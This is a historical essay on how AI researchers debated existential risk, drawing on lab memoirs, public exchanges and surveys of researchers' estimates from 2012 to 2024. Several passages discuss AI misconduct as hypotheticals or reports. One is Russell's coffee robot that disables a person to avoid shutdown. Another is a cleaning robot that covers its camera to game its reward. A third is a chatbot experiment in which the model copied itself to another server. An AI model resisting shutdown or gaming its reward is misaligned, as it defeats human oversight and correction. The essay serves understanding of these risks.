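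The complaint about credentials was boundary work, because it concerned who was entitled to speak and did not address the argument. The other replies were claims about machines or priorities that evidence could at least partly settle, though the people who made them often also commented on who really understood AI.

### Inside a leading laboratory

David Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, when it was one of the best places in the world to study deep learning. He had gone into AI largely because he feared it could cause human extinction. He wrote his account of those years from memory in 2026, after a decade of arguing that this risk was real, so it is better evidence of how the debate went in one laboratory than of how common each opinion was.

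Krueger thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, or might even look forward to machines replacing people, but he found that most had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said the AI would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

Krueger remembers that after Bostrom's book came out, Bengio said people had these concerns because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the danger on Radio-Canada and sent the group a link to the broadcast, along with an article criticising the open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and the discussion grew to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In his first email, which he reproduces, Krueger told the group that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Bengio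 disagreed with his student, but he replied that often while running a busy laboratory, which suggests that the idea had become worth answering.

Krueger believes researchers engaged with the subject only because press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. If so, the famous people had more influence inside the field than Selman's and Russell's technical explanations suggest.

By 2016 people were more polite. Krueger would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe some work on computer vision. He felt that people were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs. By then Bengio considered the concern valid and thought a few people should work on it, but he thought other problems were more pressing. He changed his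 mind much further in 2023.

### Who counted as an AI researcher

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks complained about warnings from "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". The journalist who interviewed Andrew Ng for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* similarly contrasted him, a man who built AI systems for a living, with people like Musk and Hawking, who were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies".

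In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, the same people wanted to hear from real experts in the field. Alexander replied with a list of ten living researchers, all of them highly cited professors or respected industry scientists, and added Turing and Good.

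Besides Russell and Shane Legg, the list included David McAllester, a member of the Asilomar panel who had called machines that design better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". It also included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning and had told the Puerto Rico conference that future AIs "will not be under our control". Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, had called Russell's concerns reasonable.

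Alexander's list disproved the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but one name would have been enough for that, and the list could not show how many researchers were worried. He also included people who expected superintelligence without fearing it, such as Hans Moravec, who welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. One reader objected that people who believe in AI's potential are more likely to go into AI, just as people hopeful about life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander answered that people who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant leave themselves no one to trust.

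Alexander also doubted that the field had two camps. Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought and precautions. Alexander joked that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to work on the problem and nobody to panic. The quotations support him, but he acknowledged a serious disagreement about urgency. If AI might improve very suddenly, people have to do the work beforehand.

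Russell should have been the hardest person to exclude, because he co-wrote the field's standard textbook. But according to Krueger, deep-learning researchers wrote him off as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning. Neural-network researchers had faced similar judgements only a few years earlier. The label did not answer Russell's argument about machines that pursue a fixed objective, since people train deep networks to reduce an error defined in advance. A more reasonable version of the complaint was that LeCun's sense of how the technology would develop deserved some weight, because he had been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong. Critics had already discounted Hawking for working outside AI, and they discounted Russell even though he worked within it, because they thought he belonged to the wrong part of the field.

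### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had sat on the Asilomar panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He told an interviewer in early 2015 that he left the problem of evil AI alone for the same reason that he was not "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it now would not be productive. He repeated the comparison in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and at Stanford in 2017.

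Ng offered evidence that human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Russell replied in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also objected to Ng's Mars comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering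 what people would breathe.

When to start work on a solution depends on how long the work will take and when the danger will arrive. If a solution takes 30 years and the danger is 100 years away, people can wait 70 years. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger arrives within 30 years, waiting even a year means accepting at least a one-in-ten chance of being too late. A participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), made this point in March 2015, saying that the worriers were unwilling to assume they had enough time but were not confident that AI would come soon. Oren Etzioni, citing his own poll, had treated them as people who thought superintelligence was near. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that neither Bostrom nor Turing had called it imminent.

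The asteroid comparison is imperfect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what it would take to deflect it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what an advanced AI would look like. Ng also said, "I don't know how to productively work on that", which was a better objection than the joke about Mars, and answering it required someone to find useful work to do.

Brooks was even more confident than Ng. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and pointed to the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, which has no concept of people or houses. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. But he also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".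 If so, his own estimate of centuries was also a guess, which made it a poor basis for telling everybody to relax.

In 2016 a panel of the One Hundred Year Study, the programme Horvitz had proposed to Stanford, went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots like those in films was not on the horizon and was probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He was right that the panel gave no argument, but he stretched its sentence about a race of robots into a claim that human-level AI was impossible. He also suspected the panel of tribalism but had no evidence of it.

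### Dietterich and Horvitz, January and October

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Horvitz wrote two pieces on the subject in 2015. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) appeared on a computing blog on 26 January, and *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) appeared in Communications of the ACM in October.

In January they wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". In October they omitted that sentence and wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate and address concerns" about losing control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks very small and far in the future. They called for deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to even a temporary loss of control, and for new safety practices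 if the risk proved significant.

They also revised their example of a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible. In the January version, the car drives at 300 miles per hour and runs over pedestrians, while in the October version it drives at 125 and puts them at risk. In both, the instruction is at fault, and a good system must work out what people intend and ask when it is unsure. In January they presented out-of-control superintelligence as another case of bad instructions. In October they said only that "many" such scenarios were, which allowed for other causes. They also described a danger that did not require much intelligence, an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules.

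Between January and October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz's wording on loss of control changed from a dismissal to a request for research, but their opinion probably changed much less. Both men had been among the first three to sign the open letter, and Horvitz's 2014 programme already included loss of control. In March 2015, Oregon State University reported that Dietterich welcomed Musk's gift but thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic risks. In October both men still considered such near-term problems more important. The tone may have differed partly because they wrote in January at the height of the headlines and in October for fellow computer scientists.

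The January post caused a small quarrel among people who had warned early about AI. A forum participant quoted it at length and accused Dietterich and Horvitz of playing down the danger. Others objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph and that the thread's title was unfair, and the thread is now titled *Misleading title removed*. The participant still had a good point, because the two men wanted machines that know what most people would find reasonable and notice when they have misunderstood, and in 2015 nobody knew how to build one.

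Their technical argument was about *computational complexity*, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. For many problems, the work grows very quickly. With known methods of finding the best route for a delivery van, it roughly doubles with each stop added. A machine a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more stops in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. If the first machine can handle 100 stops and each machine designs a successor a thousand times faster, the next two will handle about 110 and 120. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises steeply and there is no explosion. Michael Littman had used a similar argument in January, according to Polhemus's *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (2015).

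This was the sceptics' best argument against an intelligence explosion, but it applies most clearly to finding perfect solutions to the hardest cases of a problem. Delivery companies do well with good routes that are not the best possible, and people are intelligent without solving such problems exactly. The limits may also lie far above human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that nobody had done formal work on the question, and allowed that machines redesigning themselves "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

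In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible continuations for any computer to check, which is the combinatorial explosion that James Lighthill had complained about in 1973. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It won without solving the game. The match showed that complexity need not keep a machine below human level, but it did not show that a machine could go on improving itself without limit.

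In a video accompanying his article with Horvitz, Dietterich also mocked the idea of an intelligence chain reaction. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of uranium, and he saw no reason to expect a similar threshold if someone piled up enough "smartonium". But Bostrom's formula does not require a threshold. It depends on how quickly further improvements become harder, which nobody had measured.

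### Distraction, and the Luddite award

Ng had another reason not to talk about killer robots. In 2017 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that people were using hype about evil AI to cover up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar complaint in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article published in Scientific American in September 2019. They feared that talk of a takeover would draw attention away from AI weapons, job losses and growing inequality.

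The available evidence gives little support to the objection that one worry crowds out another in public attention. In Fast and Horvitz's study of The New York Times, fears about jobs rose along with fears about loss of control. The organisers of the open letter had also promoted research on the nearer problems, and Bostrom feared that those problems would crowd out the longer-term ones. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk less about the danger and would not show that the danger was small.

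The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought people warning about AI were distracting the public from its benefits. Every year it gives a mock prize, the Luddite Award, for the worst ideas and policies against technology. In January 2016 ITIF (2016) gave it to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had won 27% of a public vote on ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, admitted that Musk and Hawking were not really Luddites, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he accused them of "feverish hand-wringing" that would frighten policymakers and reduce support for research.

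The award was public mockery, and others mocked it in turn. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the computing society blog ACM Ubiquity, called the exercise "dumb", and Inverse's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* pointed out that Musk was a technologist and an industrialist. A little over a quarter of the votes in an open poll is not evidence of what AI researchers thought. Atkinson's prediction that the warnings would hurt research could be tested, and it failed, since companies kept spending more on AI every year.

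Etzioni also compared the worriers to Luddites and said that they often overlooked AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction. He added that an industry that neglects safety can also lose the benefits of its technology. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

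### Would a machine want power?

LeCun and Zador thought people who feared an AI takeover were confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among our primate ancestors the two went together, because clever animals won status and had more offspring. But they argued that intelligence by itself no more creates a "drive for domination" than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are clever but mostly live alone. They also argued that AI systems, which did not evolve by natural selection, have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, and that the systems' intelligence can serve any goal people give them.

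That last claim is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Brooks denied it, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell answered that the program might understand the trouble and still not count it as a problem, because nobody had made avoiding it part of the goal. LeCun and Brooks, two of the best-known risk sceptics, therefore disagreed about one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument, with LeCun taking Bostrom's view.

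LeCun disagreed with the next step in Bostrom's argument, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. He and Russell argued about it publicly on Facebook soon after the article appeared. Russell gave the example of a robot that earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a probability *p* that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and it can prevent this by disabling that person.

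- If it leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*.
- If it disables the person, its expected reward is 1.

However small *p* is, the robot does better by disabling the person, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody can switch off.

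LeCun gave a better answer. He said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. In the example, designers could subtract a penalty *c* for disabling anyone. The robot would then expect 1 − *c* from disabling someone, and would leave people alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. This solves the problem as stated, but the robot might lock the door instead if nobody thought to penalise that.

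LeCun expected designers to notice such gaps and close them as they appeared. Russell expected some gaps to remain, and a powerful enough machine to exploit them before anyone could react. They drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. Russell said the company had set its system to maximise clicks, which was the wrong goal for something that reached billions of people. LeCun said the company had seen the bad effects and changed the goal. Both descriptions were accurate, but the Facebook case does not show what would happen with a machine that could resist such a change.

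Bengio, acting as a kind of referee, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not take the remaining risk with everyone's lives. Bengio himself found it hard to deny completely that future systems might defeat people's attempts to give them safe goals, and he favoured more research. This view was very different from his earlier remark about science fiction.

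GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had looked for good objections four years earlier. Its staff read the critics of Bostrom's book and contacted senior computer scientists for *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (GiveWell, 2015). The staff found the arguments against preparing for the risks "largely unconvincing", and agreed with Russell that many critics were arguing against a fear of conscious machines with nasty emotions instead of the concern about machines that faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal. Max Tegmark had made a similar complaint in an essay for the website Edge.

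GiveWell's staff, who wanted to fund the research, also questioned the evidence in ways that many of the critics had not. People might build useful AI tools that answer questions long before they built agents that act on their own. A machine might tamper with its own reward signal and then do nothing else. Chess programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur play to beating every human, which suggests that machines may pass through the range of human ability slowly.

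The argument over whether AI would try to preserve itself continues. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton defends the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. The article's author was unimpressed by one experiment often cited for this view, because the researchers had told a chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and then shown it how to copy itself to another server.

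### How the subject became respectable

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Musk and the investor Sam Altman were its co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, led its research. Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) described a billion-dollar endowment to encourage responsible development of AI for the benefit of humanity, though the founders had only pledged the money. OpenAI gave people worried about advanced AI a well-funded place to work alongside leading deep-learning researchers, but it was also another laboratory trying to build advanced AI.

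AlphaGo's victory three months later gave people a vivid reason to think that AI was moving quickly, but no one has shown how many researchers it made more concerned about safety. It did not change Ng's mind. He repeated his line about Mars the day after AlphaGo won the first game. He said he did not object to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, probably did more to change what researchers worked on. It answered Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to do. Its authors took an ordinary cleaning robot and asked how it might cause accidents:

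- It might knock over a vase because going straight through is faster.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover its camera.
- It cannot ask its owner about every object, so it must learn from occasional feedback which things to throw away.
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

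A graduate student could run experiments on any of these problems with the software then available. The robot that covers its camera has the same fault as the vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt. But Amodei and his colleagues set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion less precise. Safety research became easier to accept partly because researchers could now do it without taking a position on Bostrom's most disputed claims.

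The paper also came partly out of the debate about those claims. In its 2015 review, GiveWell had named Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt as scientific advisers. The review lists research problems they had suggested, such as getting programs to learn people's values instead of having programmers write them out.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and attendees. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil, none of whom had been on the 2009 panel, all spoke. Yudkowsky joined Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, and Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor at Stanford, to discuss what could go wrong with AGI. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, helped organise the scientific programme.

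Many of the sceptics came to the conference too. LeCun, Etzioni and Bengio discussed whether and how people would build human-level AI. Dietterich presented work funded by a grant from Musk's gift. Ng took part in a session on jobs, which he had always said mattered more. The conference produced 23 principles for AI research, but the guest list mattered more for the early warners' standing, because researchers who had dismissed the danger were now discussing it in person with people the field had ignored ten years earlier.

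Researchers who engaged with the warnings did not necessarily agree with them. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) took its existence as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth a book. But Russell wrote that, as far as he knew, the great minds of the day were not yet thinking hard about the problem, and that a great deal of effort had gone into "various forms of denial".

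## What surveys of AI researchers have found since 2012

Lists of names showed that some AI researchers feared advanced AI, but not how many. The field has thousands of members, so either side can keep finding researchers to quote. In May 2015, the month Scott Alexander published his list, the Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted a researcher on the other side, Oren Etzioni, who thought the popular dystopian picture of AI was wrong.

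Surveys were the obvious way to find out what AI researchers thought, but most of the people who ran them had a side in the debate too. Bostrom helped run the first survey that mattered in this debate, and Etzioni ran the best-known rival survey. Katja Grace, who has run the longest series of surveys, had been a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute.

### Four groups and 170 replies

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a questionnaire, which they reported on in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, because they feared that familiar terms such as "singularity" would put some people off. They asked by what year such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then asked people to assume it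 would exist and to assign probabilities, totalling 100%, to five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
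| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The 18% in the last row depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences were the most pessimistic and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups came from, so those people also knew who was asking. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, quoted the 8% from the most-cited scientists rather than the 18%. He added that these scientists gave the highest average probability, 40%, to "on balance good".

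But only 29 of those scientists had replied, and sceptics may have been less willing to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and he let Müller and Bostrom print his reason. They pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show anything.

Readers also misunderstood the results. Müller and Bostrom reported a 31% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad, averaging the probabilities that respondents gave. The average would be the same if everyone had answered 31%, or if 31 people in 100 had been certain of a bad outcome and the rest had seen no danger. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues mistook this average for a share of respondents when they wrote, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025),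 that a third of the experts considered the development bad or extremely bad.

### Etzioni's question

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the 80 answers, a response rate of 41%:

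- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Of the respondents, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and in September he published the result under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him as seeing no danger, although he was one of the field's most prominent worriers. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, because he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same answers could be reported under the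 headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

They also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing, and that Bostrom's, unlike Etzioni's, had asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or extremely bad. The figure is relevant, but it refers to about fifteen people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

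Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his main point had been that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not explain how a question about dates could show whether respondents were afraid.

Dafoe and Russell were right about this. The quarter who answered "never" were capability sceptics, at least about superintelligence, and had little reason to fear it. The two thirds who answered "more than 25 years" could have held any view of the danger. Their answers are relevant to how urgent the problem is, and Etzioni could have argued that a distant danger deserves fewer headlines. Instead, he presented his own opinion about priorities as the fellows' opinion about risk.

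### The longest series

Since 2016, Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about HLMI's long-run effects is nearly the same as theirs, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

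| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | above 15% | about 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome (average) | – | 14% | 9% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2023 each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general, 5% for the one limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the one that named people's inability to control AI as the cause.

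Other surveys gave lower figures or asked something different. In 2019 researchers put the five-outcome question to people who had published at two of the same conferences, and the 524 who replied gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where AI would end up.

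The largest survey of 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had about 4,250 respondents, but only 4% of the people they contacted took part, as Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her own 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts summarized their answers in its title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### One set of answers, several headlines

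Suppose ten researchers give the following chances of an extremely bad outcome: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 12, 15 and 40%. The median is 5% and the average is 9%, exactly as in the 2023 survey. The spread is also close to the real one, since 58% of the actual respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. A reporter could write any of these sentences without getting a number wrong:

- Most experts see a low risk, because six of the ten answered 5% or less.
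- Most experts see a risk of at least 5%, because six of the ten answered 5% or more.
- A large minority see a serious risk, because four of the ten answered 10% or more.
- The average expert puts the risk at 9%, though one person's answer of 40% supplies nearly half of that average.

Whether 5% is "low" also depends on the outcome, because a chance that is small for rain would be very high for a plane crash.

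The most popular headline, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, reads like a joint finding, but only two of the ten imaginary researchers gave that answer. The article also described the 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The question about control had produced 10%, and all the questions allowed for disasters short of extinction. Much of the exaggeration came from the way journalists summarised the survey, though Scientific American blamed the survey itself in its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

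Opinions also vary widely around the median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Safety specialists also disagree. Of the 17 interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

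Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still think it could go extremely badly. In 2023, 68% of survey respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These worried optimists made up about 33% of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

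### How wording moves the numbers

Grace and colleagues asked respondents in two ways when HLMI would arrive. Half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist by each of several years. The other half were given several probabilities and estimated the year by which HLMI would be that likely to exist. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away when asked the first way and 17 years away when asked the second.

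Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. A newspaper could therefore cite the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI within 25 years or that they expect it in the next century.

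The answers about extinction have a similar problem. The median probability was higher for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. This is probably because a specific story is easier to imagine.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found a far larger effect. It gave one group of respondents the odds of some very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

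Grace replies that anyone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1% into her survey, not 5%. She also notes that nobody else has reported such an effect. These are reasonable points, but people who have never thought about a question may have no settled number in mind, in which case their answer depends largely on how the question is asked.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are in general. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

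The best check on whether safety enthusiasts are producing the figure is to look at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, so safety enthusiasts cannot be producing it. But many respondents may hold their opinion lightly, because one of the answers included in this group was "I can't remember thinking about this."

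Self-selection can have a large effect when nobody tries to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a median answer of about 50%. A subtler bias affects the whole profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

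### Researchers and forecasters

People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI progress on standard tests was faster than professional forecasters expected, and that AI experts underestimated it even more. The experts thought, for example, that a machine able to write a good high-school history essay was still years away.

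Those predictions could at least be checked. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign". Grace agrees that the figures are rough guesses, but she defends collecting them because the answers disprove the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried. The surveys are good enough for that purpose, but they are poor evidence of how large the danger is.

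In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate threats to humanity, including AI experts, specialists in existential risk, and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in politics and economics. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median specialist in existential risk.

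Forecasters also disagree with one another about dates. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares the researchers' date of 2047 with median dates for human-level AI of 2031 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 from the prediction market Manifold. Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, gave a much closer date of 2043, according to Grace and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, since doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a very demanding standard.

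Even forecasting specialists have trouble with wording. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks. One reader argued that this misreported the answers, because the question did not justify treating them as probabilities.

### Did concern rise?

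On the question asked most consistently, researchers did not become more concerned. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average estimate fell between the last two surveys, even though ChatGPT appeared, many prominent scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, and researchers' forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 average of 9% is also close to the 8% that the most-cited researchers gave Müller and Bostrom a decade earlier, though only 29 people answered then and the definitions differ.

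There were signs of concern as early as 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Michie's summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and then hardly changed. Respondents also came to attach more importance to Russell's problem, that an advanced machine gives you what you ask for and not what you want. By 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other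 problems, which is fairly close to what Andrew Ng had been saying.

The series is therefore more consistent with concern that already existed and became easier to voice than with concern that spread through the field after 2016. It cannot prove this, because the surveys were anonymous and did not measure who was willing to speak in public. In 2023, 55% said that other people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, which suggests why so many researchers kept quiet. A researcher could privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty and still not want to be associated with the people warning about it.

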